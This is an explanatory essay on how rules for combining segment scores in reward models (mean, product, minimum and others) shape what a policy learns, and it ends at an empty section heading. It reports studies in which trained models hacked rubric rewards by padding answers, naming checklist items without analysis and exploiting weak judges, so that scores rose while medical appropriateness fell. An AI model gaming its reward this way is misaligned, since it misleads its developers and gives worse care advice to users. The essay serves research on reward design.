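# How the rule for combining segment scores shapes what a reward model teaches

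## From segment scores to one reward

A reward model gives an AI model's output a numerical score. Developers use the score to pick the best of several outputs or to train the model that wrote them, called the policy. When the output is long, such as a mathematical solution, a medical guide, or the log of an agent's actions, the reward model often scores each segment separately, and a formula called the aggregation rule combines the segment scores into one reward. The rule may take the average of the segment scores, their product, or the lowest score. Two rules can rank the same two outputs in opposite orders from identical segment scores, so the choice of rule affects what the policy learns to write.

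Most reward models learn from human comparisons. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard procedure, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preference. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers then fit a score r to many such pairs, modelling the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 as σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores affects this probability. The score is a proxy for human judgement and can differ from it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its reward without getting better at what the designers wanted to measure.

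### Scoring in pieces

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, point out that a policy picks its tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) one after another, yet in the classical set-up it receives a single reward for all of them at the end. This makes training noisy, so it needs more samples. Scoring every token is difficult too, because the vocabulary of the Llama 3.1 model includes fragments such as "cod" and "neo", whose contribution depends on the tokens that follow. Yin and colleagues therefore score short segments, starting a new one wherever a language model's uncertainty about the next token passes a threshold. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) divides the text into sentences instead, and compares the method to marking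 an essay piece by piece before arriving at an overall mark.

Reasoning tasks give another reason to score segments. An outcome reward model judges a solution by its final answer, so it can miss a faulty step. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a PRM as a function that takes a chain of k reasoning steps and returns k numbers between 0 and 1, one for the correctness of each step.

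A segment can be a reasoning step, a sentence, a paragraph, a factual claim or an agent's action. Segment scores here run from 0 to 1, and higher is better unless stated otherwise. The output is divided into segments, each segment is scored, and the aggregation rule combines the scores into a reward, which is then used for selection or training. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) treats the step scorer, the aggregation rule (which Zheng calls the "reducer") and the selector as separate objects, because the scorer alone does not determine which output ranks first.

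Some reward models divide quality by topic and leave the text whole. A rubric reward starts from a list of criteria, such as "tells the patient to call an ambulance", and another language model, the judge, decides whether the response meets each one. A criterion may concern one sentence or the entire response. The verdicts still have to become one number, though, and the same formulas do the job. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which studies medical advice, separates two choices behind any such reward: the criteria fix what the judge checks, and the aggregation turns the verdicts into a number. The usual aggregation is a normalised weighted sum:

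R = (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights), clipped to the range from 0 to 1

Here sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds criterion i in the response and 0 otherwise, and the weight wᵢ is negative for behaviour the response should avoid. Under this formula, a reminder to stay hydrated, which is very easy for a language model to produce, can add as much to the reward as a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care, which takes clinical reasoning.

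### The rules, applied to two medical guides

Suppose a policy has written two medical guides of 40 paragraphs each. Guide A is sound throughout, and every paragraph scores 0.90. Guide B is better in 39 paragraphs, which score 0.95 each, but the remaining paragraph recommends a dangerous dose and scores 0.05. The table shows the reward each guide gets under the main aggregation rules, where s₁ to sₙ are the segment scores and n is the number of segments.

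| Rule | Formula | Guide A | Guide B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ | 36.0 | 37.1 | B |
| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n | 0.900 | 0.9275 | B |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) | 0.900 | 0.883 | A |
| Product | s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ | 0.0148 | 0.0068 | A |
| Minimum | lowest sᵢ | 0.90 | 0.05 | A |
| Maximum | highest sᵢ | 0.90 | 0.95 | B |
| Softmax-weighted mean, β = 1 | Σ wᵢsᵢ with wᵢ = exp(−βsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−βsⱼ) | 0.900 | 0.897 | A |
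| Learned weighting | Σ wᵢsᵢ with weights fitted to data | 0.900 | 0.95 − 0.90w | depends on w, the weight of the dose paragraph |

Each segment has the same score in every row, so which guide wins depends only on the rule. The guide with the dangerous dose wins under the sum, the mean and the maximum.

The sum and the mean are compensatory rules, so a high score in one place makes up for a low score in another. The dose paragraph lowers Guide B's mean only from 0.95 to 0.9275, and the drop shrinks as a guide gets longer, an effect called dilution. Under a conjunctive rule, every part must pass. A pass mark on the minimum works this way, and so does the product when each score is 0 or 1. With graded scores, the product lets good segments partly offset a bad one. If Guide B's 39 good paragraphs scored 0.97 instead of 0.95, its product would rise to 0.0152 and its geometric mean to 0.901, and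 both rules would then rank B higher, while its minimum would stay at 0.05.

For outputs with equal numbers of segments, the sum gives the same ranking as the mean, and the product gives the same ranking as the geometric mean. When lengths differ, these rankings can differ too, since the sum grows with every segment that has a positive score and the product falls with every segment that scores below 1. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, and the steps are independent, the product is the probability that all of them are correct. The geometric mean removes most of the dependence on length but keeps the sensitivity to low scores. *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses the geometric mean for reasoning about images because one catastrophic misreading of the picture can invalidate everything after it. Its step scores run from −1 to 1, so it first maps each score R to ε + (R + 1)/2.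 The small constant ε keeps a single score of −1 from making the whole product zero.

The softmax-weighted mean has a parameter, β. At β = 0, all weights are equal and the rule is the ordinary mean. As β grows, the weight shifts to the lowest scores and the result approaches the minimum. A negative β moves the result towards the maximum. The ranking of the two guides reverses at a β of about 0.92, and at β = 10 Guide B's reward has fallen to 0.054.

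In a learned weighting, the weights come from data and need not depend on the scores. The sentence-level model computes them with an attention mechanism, which language models use to relate parts of a text to one another. Each weight wᵢ is proportional to exp(q·kᵢ), where the vector q represents the whole response and kᵢ the text up to sentence i. A sentence's score in this model is the change that the sentence makes to a running reward for the text so far. If every change counted equally, the intermediate terms would cancel, leaving only the reward of the complete response, and scoring by sentence would add nothing. The designers avoided equal weights for this reason. For rubrics, *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) lists weights that designers assign and weights that a method learns from preferences, derives from correlations among criteria or adapts during training. In the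 example of the guides, equal weighting gives the dose paragraph a weight of 1/40, or 2.5%. A learned weighting has to raise this above 1/18, about 5.6%, before Guide A wins.

Many PRM studies also use the last step's score as the reward for the whole solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) lists the common choices as this rule, the product of the step scores, and their minimum.

### The direction of the scores

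Safety detectors usually score harm, so that a high number is bad. If the harm score of a segment is hᵢ = 1 − sᵢ, the names of the rules change places:

1 − min(s₁, …, sₙ) = max(h₁, …, hₙ)

Taking the minimum of quality is therefore the same rule as taking the maximum of harm. Maximum quality and maximum harm are easily confused, as Guide B shows. Both are 0.95 for Guide B, which puts it ahead of Guide A when the rule is maximum quality and far behind when the rule is maximum harm.

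The product also has a counterpart, the noisy-or, which is one minus the product of the quality scores: 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ). If the harm scores are independent probabilities, it gives the chance that at least one segment is harmful, which is 0.985 for Guide A and 0.993 for Guide B. The noisy-or ranks the guides correctly, but it barely separates the uniformly decent one from the one with a single dangerous paragraph, because forty paragraphs with a 10% risk each make it nearly certain that at least one is harmful.

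### Two places where a rule acts

Developers can apply an aggregation rule when they train the segment scorer and again when they use the trained scorer on new outputs. They may use a different rule at each stage.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that human labels for single segments are difficult to obtain, but comparisons of whole responses are plentiful. The sentence-level model, for example, learned from 64,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Developers therefore have the scorer produce provisional segment scores, combine them with some rule, and adjust the scorer until the combined scores agree with the human comparisons. Learning about parts from labels on wholes is called multiple instance learning. The rule is an assumption about how the quality of the parts leads people to prefer the whole. Yin and colleagues chose the mean because the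 preferred responses in their data seemed better on average, and they caution that another dataset may need another rule. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) explains that with a plain sum, longer texts get higher totals for their length alone when all token scores are positive.

Once the scorer is finished, a rule turns its segment scores for a new output into the reward. Yin and colleagues fit the scorer under a mean but train the policy to maximise a sum, which lets them use standard reinforcement learning software. Adding a constant c to every segment score shifts every mean by c and leaves all comparisons between responses unchanged, so the human data don't determine whether a typical segment should score above or below zero. Under a sum, the same constant adds c for each segment, so an accident of training could favour or penalise long answers.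 To prevent this, Yin and colleagues subtract from each segment score the typical score for that position in a text, then divide by the typical spread. An ordinary segment then scores near zero, and a further segment raises the total only if it scores above what is typical for its position.

### From the reward to a choice or a lesson

Best-of-N is the simplest use of a reward. The policy writes N outputs y₁ to y_N for one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the output with the highest reward R(yⱼ). Lambert stresses that this leaves the policy unchanged. Changing the aggregation rule changes the result only when it puts a different output first. Zheng measured how often that happens, with the candidates and the step scores held fixed. Each question had 32 candidate solutions, scored by a PRM from the Qwen family. The product and the geometric mean picked different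 solutions on 121 of 500 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and on 216 of 500 from MATH-500, a harder set. The share of correct answers hardly changed. Both rules got 447 right on GSM8K, and on MATH-500 the product got 372 and the geometric mean 369. Most of the disagreements on GSM8K were between two solutions that both reached the right answer, so final-answer accuracy can hide a change in which reasoning the rule selects. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* likewise found little difference between the product and the last step. When the two rules were used to choose the best of eight solutions from each of four language models, their average accuracies were within one percentage point of each other. Weighted voting, a related method, adds up the rewards of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*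 (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used different rules for the two methods, the minimum for best-of-N and the product for weighted voting.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes outputs and a training algorithm makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model in separate runs that combined its step scores by mean, product, maximum or minimum. They gave the combined reward to the last token of each solution and applied a penalty throughout the solution for drifting from the original model. The maximum gave the best accuracy on GSM8K, and the mean and the minimum made the model worse. The runs also differed somewhat in batch size and learning rate, so the combining rule may not explain all of the difference in accuracy.

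Many current methods, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compare outputs within a group. In GRPO, the policy answers the same prompt several times (eight times in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*). Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If all rewards in the group are equal, no answer is favored over another. This often happens with rules that only count passed criteria, because, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* observes, they produce many ties.

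Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small difference in reward the same effect as a large one. If Guides A and B form a group of two, their advantages are +1 and −1 whatever the gap between their rewards. Under the minimum, the gap is 0.85 and training moves the policy towards A. Under the mean, the gap is only 0.0275, but training moves the policy towards B just as strongly.

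## Averages and sums: how good segments offset bad ones

Guide B beats Guide A under the mean because 39 small gains outweigh one large loss. If one of n segments drops by D, the total falls by D and the mean falls by D/n. A rise of D/(n − 1) in each of the other segments restores both. Guide B's dose paragraph scores 0.85 less than a paragraph of Guide A, so its other 39 paragraphs each need to score only 0.85/39, or about 0.022, higher to offset this, and they score 0.05 higher. In a guide of 400 paragraphs, a rise of about 0.002 in each of the others would be enough.

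### Dilution and noise

Best-of-N and GRPO can act on a small drop in the mean segment score as readily as on a large one, but other differences between outputs can hide a small drop.

Suppose the scorer makes an independent random error, with standard deviation s, on every segment. These errors partly cancel, and the error in the mean has a standard deviation of s/√n. The effect of the bad segment shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

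(D/n) / (s/√n) = D / (s√n)

For D = 0.9 and s = 0.1, the ratio is about 1.4 with 40 segments and 0.45 with 400. It falls below 1 with more than 81 segments. Switching to the sum does not help, because it multiplies both the signal and the noise by n.

When a reward model compares two outputs, both rewards contain noise. Suppose two outputs are equally good except for one segment, which is 0.9 worse in the second. If the errors are normally distributed, the mean ranks the better output first in about 84% of comparisons at 40 segments and 62% at 400, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing only the scores of the two differing segments would almost never give the wrong order. Real differences in the quality of the other segments can hide the fault in the same way, so even a perfect scorer would not eliminate dilution.

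If every segment is better by δ, the ratio instead grows with the number of segments. The mean rises by the full δ while the noise still shrinks, so the ratio is δ√n/s. The table compares the two cases for s = 0.1.

| Segments | Signal over noise: one segment worse by 0.9 | Signal over noise: every segment better by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 0.45 | 10 |

On long outputs, then, the mean is very good at detecting slightly better writing throughout and poor at detecting a single disaster.

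### The case for averaging

Educational testing has long relied on this cancelling of errors. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define measurement error as the difference between a person's score on one occasion and their average score over many repetitions of the test. Over those repetitions the error averages zero, so errors in different parts of a test tend to offset one another. *Estimating the reliability of composite scores* (2013), a summary on the UK government's website, gives the example of an exam with two units whose reliabilities are 0.83 and 0.91, on a scale where 1 means no random error. The reliability of the combined mark was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on the weights and the statistical model. It was always higher than the weaker unit's reliability, but not always higher than the stronger unit's.

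Averaging cancels only random errors. Lee and Harris treat systematic influences, such as biased raters or the effect of verbal skill on a mathematics test, as threats to validity, and note that reliability estimates rarely account for them. If a judge overrates confident prose in every paragraph, the average keeps all of that bias.

Adding also works well when all the items measure the same thing. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) model the probability that a response meets criterion j as F(aⱼ(z − bⱼ)), where z is the response's overall quality, bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty, aⱼ is how sharply the criterion separates good responses from poor ones, and F is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If F is the logistic curve, the estimates of z rank responses by the sum of aⱼ over the criteria they meet. If F is the normal curve, which the paper uses,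 difficulty also matters, and once the criteria differ, no fixed set of points captures all the information at every level of quality. Still, training on these estimates rather than ordinary rubric points increased the share of criteria met by only 1.7 percentage points, averaged over four datasets with one training run per method, so a plain sum seems to lose fairly little under these conditions.

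The conditions are that every criterion becomes easier to meet as overall quality rises, and that the verdicts are independent once overall quality is known. An otherwise excellent guide that contains a dangerous dose does not fit these conditions well, because under this model 39 good paragraphs are evidence that the 40th failed by chance.

Whether a strength should make up for a weakness also depends on what the parts are for. *Testing in Higher Education* (Yocarini, 2019) discusses Dutch degree programmes that award credits based on a student's average grade, so a high grade in one course can compensate for a low one in another. This is reasonable for first-year psychology courses, which are largely interchangeable introductions. Yocarini advises against it in a specialised master's programme, where each course covers something a future specialist has to know. The same distinction applies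 to a long answer, where a lively example can make up for a dull introduction but not for an incorrect dose that a patient might take.

Research on hiring and admissions also supports simple addition. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) reports that combining scores by a fixed rule predicts later performance as well as or better than an assessor's overall impression. Equal weights often do almost as well as weights fitted to data if each score is positively related to the outcome and to the other scores. One exception relevant to rubrics is that adding weak predictors to a strong one with equal weight can make the prediction worse.

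### Padding

In an exam, the number of questions is fixed and the candidate cannot add easy ones. A policy can often choose how many segments it writes. If an output has n segments with mean M, then adding k segments that each score p changes the mean by

k(p − M) / (n + k)

The mean therefore rises whenever new segments score above it. Adding 60 paragraphs that score 0.95 raises Guide B's mean from 0.9275 to 0.941. The dangerous paragraph is still there, and a reader may now have to read 100 paragraphs to find it. Such padding can't raise the mean above 0.95, its own score.

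The sum has no such ceiling. The same 60 paragraphs raise Guide B's sum from 37.1 to 94.1. Even mediocre paragraphs scoring 0.50 would add 30 points to the sum, although they would lower the mean to 0.671. The sum therefore rewards length itself, and this incentive can return in reinforcement learning even when developers trained the scorer using a mean.

The mean also has a weakness, since it rewards leaving out weaker segments. Suppose a guide has 39 paragraphs that each score 0.95 and one on a difficult but necessary subject, where the best the policy can score is 0.70. Deleting that paragraph raises the mean from 0.944 to 0.95 but lowers the sum by 0.70.

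Rubrics partly limit padding because the list of criteria doesn't grow with the response, so extra text raises the reward only if it meets another criterion. But unless a criterion penalises irrelevant material, extra text doesn't lower the reward either, and a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that learn to pad their responses to satisfy criteria about completeness without adding substance.

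### A fixed price for every criterion

Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy's response meets criterion i. Leaving aside the clipping at 0 and 1, the expected reward under the normalised weighted sum is

E[R] = (w₁p₁ + … + wₘpₘ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Raising pᵢ by 0.1 always adds the same amount to the expected reward, no matter how hard the criterion is or how badly the response does on the others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes this as a fixed rate of reward for each criterion. Because the rate doesn't depend on difficulty, a policy gains most by improving on the criteria that are easiest to meet.

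Suppose a rubric averages two equally weighted criteria, a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to stay hydrated. If the policy gets the urgency right with probability 0.4 and includes the reminder with probability 0.5, its expected reward is 0.45. Learning to add the reminder every time raises this to 0.70, with no improvement in medical judgement. If the response instead earns the reward only when it meets both criteria, and the two events are independent, the expected reward starts at 0.20 and always adding the reminder raises it to 0.40. Further progress then has to come from better decisions about urgency, and each improvement in those raises the expected reward by twice as much as it would under the average.

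Once every response in a GRPO group contains the reminder, the reminder no longer affects their ranking, and only the harder criteria still can. But rubrics often have dozens of criteria, and the text that the policy learned to add along the way stays in its answers. The researchers present the fixed-price argument as a claim about what the reward favours, not as a proof of where training will end up.

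They tested the incentive before training anything. They took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made one kind of edit at a time, and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Rewording an answer moved the reward by 1.1 points, a rough measure of the judge's noise. Mentioning a specific checklist item, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by only 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore lose its most important advice, mention a checklist item, and still gain about six points.

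### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, trained two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions using GRPO for 300 steps each. The reward was the weighted sum of a judge's verdicts on the criteria in a rubric, usually 20 to 30 per rubric.

A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored responses on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage measures how well a response meets a checklist written for the particular question, much like the checklists used in training. Appropriateness measures whether the response gets the decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly. It uses criteria that practising clinicians wrote and that were not used in training.

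Averaged over three training runs of the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer became about four times as long. In the larger model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. One test message read, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in text that could distract the user from seeking care. In a repeat of the training with saved intermediate versions, most of the damage appeared within the first 50 steps.

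The size of the loss depends on the judge. Appropriateness fell by 8 points instead of 28 when the judge came from the same family as the one used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians' verdicts nearly as well as physicians agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on balanced F1, a measure of agreement), but it does worse on complex responses. The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Two judges from different model families, comparing pairs of medical answers without a rubric, also preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of decided comparisons and the other in 94%.

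The researchers then varied the training set-up. The table gives results for the smaller model, averaged over three runs for each trained version.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, maximum length halved | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted more | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
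| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drift | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Weighted sum with an added appropriateness criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with an added appropriateness criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

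Length alone does not explain the loss. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about one point. Grouping the criteria raised it by nine points, with answers almost as long as before. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help, although they made up only 13.5% of the list.

At its strongest setting, the KL penalty, which penalizes drift from the original model, restored most of the appropriateness. But it mostly prevented the policy from changing, so coverage rose by less than two points and the answers stayed close to their original length. At weaker settings, appropriateness stayed between 25 and 28.

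The training questions themselves do not seem to be the cause. When the researchers also trained the model to imitate a public set of example responses, each the best of six by rubric score, its appropriateness rose to 66.3. Choosing the best of six optimizes the score far less than 300 steps of reinforcement learning do.

### What a different combination recovered

In the grouped version, the researchers kept the wording of every criterion and told the judge that all criteria in a group had to be met. This recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. Asking the judge to read the whole checklist and give a single score from 1 to 10 recovered 10.7 points.

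Their own method, ProRubric, goes further and rewrites the rubric. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. It describes each group in a short paragraph and adds a failure clause, which names an error that makes the whole group fail. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the original rubric had 32 separate criteria, including one for simply stating that the pain followed an accident. ProRubric turned them into four groups covering emergency recognition, possible causes, expected examinations and clear communication. The emergency group fails if the response presents the situation as not urgent.

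Repeating the earlier edits shows how the incentives changed. With grouping alone, naming an item lowered the score by 0.3 points instead of raising it by 7.3. Under ProRubric, recommending an unnecessary test lowered the score by 5.8 points, mostly because of the failure clauses. The model trained with ProRubric scored 36.8 for appropriateness. Its reply to the five-word message about the baby was half as long as before and met both of the clinicians' criteria.

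A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within each group reached 36.3, practically the same as with a strict pass-or-fail rule, so the results do not show that the strict rule is best. A version with all criteria in one group reached 36.9, but about two thirds of its GRPO groups had identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from them. In all the better versions, the reward no longer adds up separate verdicts on single criteria.

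These comparisons may also have changed more than the aggregation rule. The judge combined the criteria itself, giving one verdict per group or one score for the whole response. A judge that scores a response as a whole may mark it down for being long-winded even if no criterion mentions this. Multiplying the separate verdicts that the judge had already given for the weighted sum would have tested the rule more cleanly.

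ProRubric also leaves much of the loss in place, at 36.8 against 54.1 for the untrained model. It still adds the groups together, so a policy can offset failing one group by passing another, and adding material still raises the reward. ProRubric's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's. When two judges compared medical answers without a rubric, one preferred ProRubric's and the other preferred the untrained model's. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also criticizes sums for letting extras offset failures on essentials. Its method sets the content reward to zero when a response fails an essential criterion.

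### Results outside medicine

The researchers also ran the same training on science questions, general dialogue and creative or practical writing. To compare the four domains, they scored 200 responses from each on four general criteria: answering the main request first, fitting the user's situation, leaving out unhelpful or repeated material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The first two columns of numbers show how edits to the untrained model's answers changed the weighted-sum reward, and the last two show how appropriateness changed after training.

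| Domain | Naming an item | Adding unrequested substance | Trained on the weighted sum | Trained with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Medical answers declined the most on this measure, and medicine is also where merely mentioning something raised the reward most. Many of the science criteria require a derivation, which a policy cannot fake by mentioning a term. Science answers still got worse on this measure because correct but unrequested material also raised the reward. It is less clear whether they got worse overall. One rubric-free judge preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 comparisons, apparently because its answers were more complete, while the other mostly preferred the untrained model. In dialogue, both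 judges preferred the trained policy, and most of the decline in appropriateness came from the criterion on unhelpful or repeated material.

Writing improved under the weighted sum, even though unrequested material earned nearly as much there as in medicine. The researchers have no firm explanation. The rubrics also differed between domains, averaging 7.5 criteria in science and 27 to 32 elsewhere, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric. Some tasks also call for breadth, such as ResearchQA, which tests how fully an answer covers a research question. On that test, the smaller model scored slightly higher with the weighted sum (62.9) than with ProRubric (61.1).

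### Judge errors and missing criteria

In May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI reported a similar pattern in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* but explained it differently. They consider two causes. The judge may credit criteria that the response does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

To study judge errors, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models checked the verdicts. Every 25 training steps, they calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge, by weight, all three panel members rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate.

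With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. A policy trained with a weak judge was therefore increasingly learning to get credit for things it had not done. These rates are probably too low, since they count only cases that the whole panel rejected.

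Using a stronger judge did not solve the problem. In the medical run with that judge, the three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

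Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics have too few criteria about what to avoid. Criteria that ask for something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and responses met 42.5% of them after training, up from 27.6%. Criteria about errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%, and performance on them fell slightly. Answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. This part of the evidence is correlational, because no run used a rubric with more criteria about what to avoid.

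Mahmoud and colleagues varied the judge but used the same weighted sum in every run, so their results cannot show whether another aggregation rule would have helped. They do show that the judge matters, although with one run per set-up they cannot show how much results vary by chance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the training judge and varied how the criteria were combined, so it cannot show how much of the loss a better training judge would have prevented. It does contain a sign of judge error. For the untrained model, 27.5% of the clinicians' criteria were credited by a judge from the training judge's family but rejected by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For the policy trained on the weighted sum, the share was about 45%.

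The same study gives some support to the missing-criteria explanation. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, worth between a sixth and a third of the total weight, which asked the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the reward still a weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as from grouping the original criteria. Adding the criterion to ProRubric brought the score to 43.1, higher than either change alone. The researchers discount this result because the new criterion closely resembles what the clinicians' criteria measure. That is a fair reason not to credit the result to their method, but the gain without changing the sum still shows that a missing criterion can account for part of the loss.

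Judge errors also limit what grouping can achieve. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by type. The most common error, at about a third of cases, was accepting a response that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Grouping creates many more multi-part criteria. If the judge passes a group after checking only its easy items, the policy can again earn the reward without getting the important decision right.

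## Minimum, product and maximum: when extreme segments decide

The mean gives every segment the same influence on the reward. The minimum and maximum each use only one segment's score, while the product is most sensitive to the lowest scores. The minimum and product make a dangerous paragraph much harder to hide in a long output. But scoring errors can badly distort the reward under the minimum, product or maximum, and each of these rules changes the policy's incentive to write more or less.

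### What each rule rewards

Under the minimum, improving the worst segment's score raises the reward by the same amount, until another segment becomes the worst. Improving any other segment adds nothing. Suppose one guide has 40 paragraphs that score 0.70, and another has 39 that score 0.95 and one that scores 0.60. The minimum ranks the first guide higher, 0.70 to 0.60, although the second is much better in all but one paragraph. That ranking makes sense if a score of 0.60 means the paragraph could hurt someone. If it only means the paragraph is dull, the rule discards nearly all the useful information in the scores.

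The product reverses the ranking of these two guides. The second guide gets 0.081 and the first gets less than 0.000001, because multiplying 40 mediocre scores together gives a number close to zero.

If the score of one segment rises by a small amount d, the product rises by

d × (the product of all the other scores)

In Guide B, the scores of the 39 good paragraphs multiply to 0.135, so raising the dose paragraph's score by 0.01 adds 0.00135 to the reward. Raising a good paragraph's score by 0.01 adds only 0.00007, a nineteenth as much, because that gain is multiplied by the dose paragraph's 0.05. The policy gains most from improving its weakest segment, as it does under the minimum, but under the product it also gains a little from improving the others.

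The gain from a repair also depends on the other faults in the output. If Guide B had a second paragraph scoring 0.05, repairing the first would raise the product by only a nineteenth as much. If every score is either 0 or 1, repairing one of two faults adds nothing. A policy whose answers usually contain several faults therefore learns little from a strict product.

Taking the maximum of the segments' quality scores rewards a response only for its best segment. A guide with one paragraph at 0.99 and 39 at 0.10 beats a guide with 40 paragraphs at 0.95. This can suit a list of ideas when the reader needs only one good idea, but it does not suit medical advice, where the reader may act on any paragraph.

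### How noise moves the lowest score

Random scoring errors largely cancel in a mean but not in a minimum, because the lowest score usually belongs to a segment the scorer underrated.

Suppose all n segments have the same true score μ, and the scorer adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s to each. The minimum lies above some value t only if every score does, so

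P(minimum > t) = [1 − Φ((t − μ)/s)]ⁿ

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The expected minimum under this distribution is μ − cₙs, where cₙ depends only on the number of segments. The table gives cₙ and the expected minimum for μ = 0.90 and s = 0.1.

| Segments | cₙ | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.75 |
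| 40 | 2.16 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.65 |

An output with 40 segments therefore has to be about 0.06 better in every segment to match the expected minimum of an output with 10. The penalty grows slowly, and most of it comes within the first few dozen segments. The sign reverses for the maximum, whose expected value is μ + cₙs (ignoring the ceiling at 1), because each additional segment is another chance for an error to raise the score.

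When two outputs have the same number of segments, both minimums fall by a similar amount, so the rule should be judged by how often it still ranks the better output first. The next table shows this for s = 0.1 in two cases. In one, a single segment of the worse output has a true score of 0.05 and all other segments in both outputs have 0.95. In the other, every segment of the worse output is 0.05 lower.

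| Rule | Segments | One segment worse by 0.9 | Every segment worse by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 | 84% | 99% |
| Mean | 400 | 62% | over 99.9% |
| Minimum | 40 | over 99.9% | 78% |
| Minimum | 400 | over 99.9% | 84% |

The minimum is very good at detecting a single severe fault that the mean misses, but it is worse at detecting writing that is slightly better throughout. No combining rule can detect a fault that isn't reflected in the segment scores, such as a dangerous paragraph scored 0.95.

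The product lies between the two. The dose paragraph divides Guide B's product by 19. Random errors with s = 0.1 typically multiply or divide the product by about 2 with 40 segments and about 8 with 400. A single bad segment therefore stands out in the shorter text, but noise can hide it in the longer one, so the product is also subject to a form of dilution.

### False alarms

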